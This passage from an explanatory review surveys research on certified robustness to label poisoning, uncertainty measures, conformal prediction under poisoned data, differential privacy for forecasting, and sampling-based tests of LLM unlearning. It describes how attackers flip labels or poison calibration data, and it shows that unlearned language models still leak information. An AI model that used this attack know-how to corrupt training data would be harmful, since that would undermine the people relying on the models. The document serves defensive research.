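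|*Q*ᵢ₁| + … + |*Q*ᵢₘ| ≤ 1/*C* for every training example *i*.

No example's *g*ᵢ can then exceed 1, however the attacker sets the labels, and giving every example the full weight *C* is always optimal. The attacker can no longer influence the weights, so the inner training problem disappears. The prediction is the sign of *ỹ*₁*Q*ₜ₁ + … + *ỹ*ₘ*Q*ₜₘ, and the best attack is to flip the labels whose terms contribute most to the current prediction, starting with the largest term.

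For example, if five training examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is 9. Flipping the first label turns 4 into −4 and lowers the total to 1, so the prediction stays the same. Flipping the second as well lowers the total to −5 and changes the prediction, so the model withstands exactly one flip. The certificate can be computed in polynomial time, because the slowest step is sorting the contributions, which takes time roughly proportional to *m* log *m*. A similar method works for networks trained with a squared-error loss, because their predictions are also fixed weighted sums of the labels.

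A small *C* limits the influence of any one example, which tends to make a model more robust but can make it less accurate. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained competitive.

### Voting models

The same paper improves an older defence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A flipped label affects only the model trained on that part. The original certificate treats each model as a black box, so it has to assume that one flip can change the model's vote. The new method, EnsembleCert, uses ScaLabelCert to determine how many flips each model can withstand.

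Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 between two classes, with ties going to the leader. If two models switch, the vote is tied and the leader still wins, so an attacker must switch three. If one flip can switch any model, three flips are enough to change the result, and the certificate covers two. If switching each model takes at least five flips, the attacker needs at least 15, and the certificate covers 14.

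Some models usually take fewer flips to switch than others, and with two classes the attacker picks those. With more classes, the attacker must also choose which class each model switches to. Switching a model from the leading class to the runner-up closes the gap between them by two votes, while switching it to a third class closes the gap by only one but may take fewer flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that finding the combination with the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, solvable here in time proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of models. The number of flips needed to push a model towards a particular class is hard to compute exactly, so they use upper and lower bounds, which were nearly equal in their experiments.

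On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified 219 flips for the median correctly classified test image with ten models and 173 with 1,000. The improvement of up to 26.5% is measured against the black-box certificate for 1,000 models, each trained on only 50 images. With ten models, the black-box certificate could cover at most five flips, even if the vote were unanimous. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 12 models withstood 356 flips and 1,200 models withstood 82.

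These results come from models with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps them from following individual examples too closely. With very weak regularisation, the pattern on CIFAR-10 reversed, and robustness grew almost in proportion to the number of models. The advice to use few models therefore applies only if each is already robust. In that case, it may be better not to split the data at all. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than the corresponding group of voting models. On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert could still certify some images after 1,000 label flips (2% of the labels).

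For CIFAR-10, the researchers certified only a network with one hidden layer, which they placed on top of features from SimCLR, an existing network that had learned from images without labels. The certified network has no non-linear step, so it can only compute linear functions of those features. This design is legitimate if the attacker can change only labels, but most of the deep learning happens outside the certified part, so the result does not show that a modern image classifier can be certified end to end.

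### Infinite width and narrow threat models

All these neural-network certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has *w* units, the output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times (ln *w*)/√*w*, with a probability that approaches 1 as *w* grows. A certificate therefore holds with high probability if the network is wide enough. However, researchers have not worked out the constants, so nobody can calculate whether 1,000 units, for example, is enough. The main experiments use the infinite-width formulas directly, so they do not show what width is enough either. EnsembleCert can also use certificates made for finite networks, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, but the available method is slow and its guarantees are loose.

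Faster certificates may have to be less exact. On Citeseer, an incomplete version of LabelCert for several classes used far fewer variables than the exact one and gave nearly the same results (34.7% instead of 35.3% for SGC after one label flip). The workshop poster *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) lists faster, less exact certificates as future work.

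LabelCert and ScaLabelCert also have a narrow threat model, which covers changed labels but not altered images, new examples or deleted ones. An attacker who can upload pictures to a website where a company collects its data may be able to make all of these changes. Levine and Feizi's original method does cover inserted and deleted examples. The label certificates apply only to single answers, so the sets of answers that conformal prediction produces need separate guarantees.

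### Why a certificate is not the same as security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They write mainly about attacks on the input of a trained model, and some of their objections apply to poisoned training data better than others do.

A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. Certified accuracy takes correctness into account, but measuring it requires the right answers, which a company does not have for new inputs. A certificate also does not show whether an attack has taken place, but it can still be useful when the labels have already been poisoned. Suppose the labels in a company's database contain eight malicious flips, and a certificate computed from them covers up to ten. The clean labels are within ten flips of the ones in the database, so a model trained on the clean labels would have made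 the same prediction. The company can rely on this without knowing whether anyone attacked it, as long as it is confident that nobody changed more than ten labels.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate for one way of measuring changes to an input may not protect against an attacker who uses another, and that the certified distance is hard to interpret. The distance is easier to interpret for label flipping, where it is the number of labels changed. If no worker labelled more than 200 of the CIFAR-10 images, a certificate for 219 flips covers anything a single worker could have done to the labels.

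Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. This concern is greater for LabelCert because, when it finds that a prediction is not robust, its solution lists labels whose flipping would change the prediction. To use this list, an attacker would need the training data and the details of the model, and would have to act before training. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving only trusted people access to certificates, which seems sensible here too. The owner of the data could use the same list to decide which labels to check by hand.

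Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" will make people careless about other protections. They accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think that the way researchers present certificates makes false confidence likely. There is some evidence for this in Munich. MCML's *From Vulnerable to Verified* (2025), a summary of LabelCert for a general audience, says in its subtitle that exact certificates "shield" models, and calls the work "the first provable defence against label poisoning in deep learning". Levine and Feizi had published a provable defence that works with neural networks years earlier. LabelCert also measures a model's robustness without improving it, so it is not really a defence. If a model fails the test, its owner still has to protect the labels or train a different model.

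## Statistical guarantees and experiments on uncertainty and privacy

A certificate shows that poisoned data cannot change a prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. A doctor who uses a model also needs to know how likely an error is, and patients whose records were used to train it need to know that it will not reveal those records. Researchers at relAI work on both problems. Most of their guarantees are statistical, and only experiments can show how useful the methods are.

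### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from chance and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a sensible forecaster would give heads a probability of 50% both for a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses and for an untossed coin that has either two heads or two tails. More tosses will not reduce the uncertainty about the first coin, which is aleatoric, but a single toss removes the epistemic uncertainty about the second.

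A model that outputs only "50%" does not distinguish the two cases. Researchers therefore often train several models, called an ensemble, and look at how much they disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) develops a general way to quantify this disagreement. The Konrad Zuse Schools programme supported Yusuf Sale's work on the paper, and Eyke Hüllermeier belonged to relAI's founding steering committee.

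A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Let *L*(*q*, *p*) be the expected penalty for forecasting *q* when outcomes follow the probabilities *p*. Let *p̄* be the ensemble's average forecast, and let E average over the members, treating each member's forecast *p* in turn as the truth. Then

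E[*L*(*p̄*, *p*)] = E[*L*(*p*, *p*)] + E[*L*(*p̄*, *p*) − *L*(*p*, *p*)].

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the penalty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The second is the epistemic part, the extra penalty for not knowing them.

Each scoring rule gives different measures. Suppose one of an ensemble's two members gives an X-ray a 90% probability of showing a fracture and the other gives it 60%. The table shows the resulting measures for three common rules.

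| Scoring rule | Penalty | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| Brier | Sum of squared differences between forecast and outcome | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.045 |
| Zero-one | 1 if the most probable class is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

The log rule gives the entropy-based measures that most researchers use. Under the zero-one rule, epistemic uncertainty is zero here because both members assign the highest probability to a fracture, so learning which is right would not change the diagnosis.

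Hofman and colleagues tested the measures on three tasks, and no single rule was best for all of them. In selective prediction, a model passes its most uncertain cases to a person. The researchers prove that cases are best handed over in order of expected loss, which is the total uncertainty for whichever loss the user cares about. An experiment with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on forest-cover data gave the same result. With only two classes, all three rules give the same order. The proof relies on the true probabilities, so an ensemble whose members are all confidently wrong will still keep cases that it should hand over.

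The second task was to detect images unlike the training data. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and images from other collections. They measured how often a foreign image received a higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one; random guessing would give 0.5. With an ensemble and foreign images from the related CIFAR-100 collection, the log rule scored 0.860, Brier 0.852 and zero-one 0.762.

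In active learning, the third task, the learner chooses which examples a person should label next. The zero-one measure did best on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and several sets of medical images. This is likely because a label is less informative when all the members already agree on the class, and the zero-one measure is zero exactly when they do. Sale and Hüllermeier have since worked with Gitta Kutyniok and Christopher Bülte on measures for regression, where the model predicts a number. LMU Munich lists their paper among those accepted by the conference UAI.

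### Is the split useful?

Nobody can observe a model's true epistemic uncertainty, so researchers have to judge measures of it by how much they help with other tasks. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found the entropy-based measures to violate properties that such measures should have. Their own zero-one measure is oddly zero in the X-ray example, where the two forecasts are 30 percentage points apart. They reply that a measure can work well on a task despite such problems.

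The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what one can measure. With a camera that recorded the speed and spin of the first coin, one might predict some of its tosses, and part of the "irreducible" chance would turn out to be missing information.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package for measuring uncertainty and uses it to benchmark many methods. Sale and Hüllermeier are co-authors, and Sale again acknowledges funding from the Zuse programme, so the package counts as relAI work. MCML lists the paper as an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

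Code for uncertainty methods used to be scattered across research projects, and existing collections typically supported only one machine learning framework. The new package takes an existing model from PyTorch, scikit-learn or Flax and converts it, for example into an ensemble. It then represents the uncertainty, computes measures of it and evaluates them on a task. Users can replace one step without rewriting the others. The package also handles language models, graph neural networks and streaming data.

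In the benchmark's selective prediction test on ImageNet, a large image collection, a single ordinary network was hard to beat. Ensembles clearly helped detect images unlike those in the training data. Evidential methods, which train one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty, did badly on both tasks. One of them was PostNet, which relAI's director Stephan Günnemann co-developed in 2020.

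The most surprising results were for active learning, where most methods did no better than choosing examples at random on two tabular datasets. None beat margin sampling, a simple strategy that picks the examples whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. Total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty, although in theory only the epistemic part shows where more data would help. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well, but the gap was smaller. This qualifies the 2025 result without contradicting it, because the main experiments there compared epistemic measures only with one another. Hofman and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where new labels are useful. They also note that the problem could be poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea itself. For now, the case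 for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is stronger for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for deciding what to label.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Unlike these measures, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how often the model will be wrong, by replacing the single answer with a set of answers.

Suppose engineers have trained a classifier and have 99 further examples with known answers, called the calibration data. For each example, they compute a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the set should contain the true answer 90% of the time, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new input consists of every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives an X-ray a 70% probability of a fracture, 25% of a sprain and 5% of no injury, the set is "fracture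 or sprain".

The 90th smallest score is the right threshold because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when one ranks it with the other 99. It takes one of the first 90 places with a probability of 90%, and then the set contains the true answer. In general, for a chosen error rate *α*,

Pr[*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)] ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *C*(*x*) is the set for the input *x* and *y* is the true answer. Nothing in the argument depends on how good the classifier is. A bad one also satisfies the guarantee, but usually with larger sets.

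The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new example and the calibration examples is equally likely. In practice, new data must resemble the calibration data. If a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating much older patients, the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over both possible calibration samples and inputs. With 99 scores, the true rate for a particular calibration sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Averaging over inputs means that easy cases can make up for hard ones. Hofman and colleagues checked this with datasets in which several people had labelled each image, which allowed them to estimate the probability of every answer for a single image. On the MiceBone dataset, with each of four conformal methods, the sets contained the true answer about 90% of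 the time overall, but only 74% to 79% of the images had a set with at least a 90% chance of containing it. For a patient with an unusual condition, the chance may therefore be much lower than 90%.

### Conformal prediction with poisoned data

An attacker who adds mislabelled examples to the calibration data can raise the threshold and make the prediction sets uselessly large. Poisoning the training data can ruin individual sets, but it leaves the average guarantee intact as long as the calibration data remain exchangeable with new data, because calibration happens after training.

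*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) presents a method that limits both attacks. The Zuse programme funded the work, and Yan Scholten joined relAI in 2023, according to his Technical University of Munich profile page.

The method extends Levine and Feizi's voting models to conformal prediction. It assigns each training image to a part according to the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting one image does not move the others. An answer's score depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it. The method divides the calibration data in the same way and computes a separate set of answers from each part. The final set contains only the answers that appear in enough of these sets.

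A formula based on the binomial distribution determines how many sets must contain an answer for it to be kept while preserving the 90% guarantee on clean data. With 22 calibration parts, an answer must appear in at least 18 sets. An attacker who changes four calibration examples can affect at most four sets, so an answer that appears in all 22 is certain to stay. With five changes, this proof no longer guarantees that any answer will stay.

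The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house-number images. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a target of 90%. A change means inserting an example, deleting one or flipping a label. Altering an image counts as two changes. The last column shows how many sets provably cannot lose an answer.

| Data under attack | Parts | Average set size | True answer in set (clean data) | Sets that cannot lose an answer |
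|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 0.94 | 90.2% | Over 93% after 4 changes |
| Training | 100 | 3.18 | 90.7% | Over 34% after 4 changes |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3.41 | 92% | Over 31% after 3 changes to each |

Protecting the calibration data has almost no downside. The average set size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the sets are empty, which can happen when a classifier is right more than 90% of the time. Attackers can't remove an answer from an empty set, so these sets presumably count towards the 93%. The method is even better at preventing attackers from adding answers. After 15 changes to the calibration data, over 87% of the sets still provably could not grow.

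Protection against poisoned training data requires much larger sets of answers. A user who would normally get about one answer gets three out of ten, and only a third of the sets have a guarantee after four changes. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and 100 training parts, the average set contained about 43 answers, too many to be useful. Using classifiers pretrained on ImageNet reduced this to about 18, but the guarantee then no longer covers the ImageNet data. Dividing the training data lowers accuracy without increasing computing time. Training 100 classifiers on small parts of CIFAR-10 took 2.4 hours, slightly less than training one on all the data. But when Scholten and Günnemann divided CIFAR-100 into only ten parts, each classifier's accuracy fell from at least 70% to about 30%.

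### Differential privacy for forecasts

Attackers may also want to learn what the training data contain. Differential privacy limits what they can find out by adding randomness to the algorithm. Let *M* be a randomised algorithm, such as one that trains a model, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ in one unit of sensitive information. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *O* of possible outputs,

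Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + *δ*.

Suppose that without a patient's record, there is a 1% chance that a hospital's published model leads an insurer to reject the patient. If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is 0, including the record can multiply that chance by at most e (about 2.72), raising it to about 2.7%. With *ε* = 5, it could rise to more than 99%, so a large *ε* offers little protection. A positive *δ* lets the chance exceed these limits by a small amount.

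Private training of a neural network usually limits how much each example can influence a training step, then adds random noise. The standard calculation of *ε* assumes that a sensitive item belongs to a single example. This assumption fails in forecasting, where engineers cut a long series, such as hourly traffic counts, into overlapping windows, so one measurement can appear in many examples. The calculation may then underestimate how much information leaks.

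*Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard et al., 2025) derives the correct bounds. Its connection to relAI is looser than that of the other papers. Günnemann is a co-author, but the acknowledgements do not mention the school, and Jan Schuchardt did the work during an internship at Morgan Stanley.

The calculation depends on how likely a training step is to use a particular measurement. In one of the paper's settings, each step draws 32 of 320 series and one window from each. A window from the series that includes the measurement has a 10% chance of containing it, so a step uses the measurement with a probability of 1%. An attacker does not know which steps use it, so the random choice adds privacy. Drawing several windows from the same series would give the measurement more chances to leak, and the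 researchers found that drawing a single window gave better privacy over many steps.

They trained four types of network on traffic data with *δ* = 10⁻⁷ and measured the forecasts' error with a score that also covers their stated uncertainty. The best network, DeepAR, had an error of 0.124 without privacy, 0.145 with *ε* = 1 and 0.157 with *ε* = 0.5. The strictest setting increased its error by 27% and the errors of the other three networks by roughly half. All four still did better than a simple seasonal forecast, which had an error of 0.251 without privacy.

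These figures apply to one measurement at one time, not to all of a person's data. Someone who drives past the same sensor every morning contributes to hundreds of measurements, and the guarantee for all of them together is weaker. Schuchardt and colleagues also derive bounds for longer periods and for everything one person contributes, which a city would need to protect its commuters' habits.

### Has a language model forgotten?

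Differential privacy has to be in place before training. A company that has already trained a language model on private or copyrighted text can try to remove the information, which researchers call machine unlearning. Usually there is no proof that this has worked, so the company has to test the model.

Many tests use only one answer to each question, generated by always choosing the most probable next word. Chatbots usually choose words at random according to their probabilities, so users may see answers that the test never produced. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) therefore sample many answers to each question and calculate an upper bound on the probability of a leak. The Zuse programme funded this work too.

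If none of 1,024 answers reveals the information, the bound is about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That may sound safe, but it would still allow about 3,000 leaks in a million answers. A second bound covers partial leaks. Let *F* be the share of *n* sampled answers that reveal more than a chosen amount. With probability 1 − *α*, the chance that the next answer does so is at most

*F* + √(ln(1/*α*) / (2*n*)).

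For 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the second term is 3.8%. This bound is therefore much looser when leaks are rare.

The team tested a version of the language model Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The single most probable answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but some randomly sampled answers leaked it. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The test could not rule out leaks that frequent, though the true rate could be well below the bound.

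The researchers also sampled 1,024 answers to one question from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Some unlearning methods that looked equally good when judged by a single answer differed clearly in how much their other answers revealed. Safety tests that judge a single answer have the same weakness. For three small chatbot models, randomly sampled answers were more toxic on average than the most probable answers.

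To reduce the leaks, Scholten and colleagues trained models to give less varied answers to questions about the forgotten material while keeping other answers varied. This worked in their experiments and had little effect on the models' general performance. But it may hide the information rather than delete it, because a model that always gives the same harmless answer could still store the facts in its parameters.

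The test can miss such facts because its bounds apply only to the exact questions asked. Someone who rephrases a question or examines the model's internal calculations may recover more. The bounds also assume that the researchers can recognise a leak, and a keyword search will miss an answer that describes a character without naming them. A company that has to show it deleted someone's data would need to test many different questions and attacks, and the results still wouldn't prove the deletion, only provide evidence for it.

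### What experiments and proofs can each show

Scholten and Günnemann's guarantee for clean data holds for any number of training parts, and only the experiments showed that two or three classifiers produced unusually large sets and that four were enough to avoid this. The inequality for differential privacy also holds for a model that outputs pure noise, so someone has to measure how good a private forecast is. Experiments can also show that a plausible theory does not help in practice, as the benchmark did for epistemic uncertainty in active learning.

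An attacker can delete four of CIFAR-10's training images in about 10¹⁷ ways and can also insert any images, so only a proof can cover all the possible changes. Differential privacy likewise limits attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided the software adds the noise correctly and the guarantee protects the unit that matters to the people in the data.
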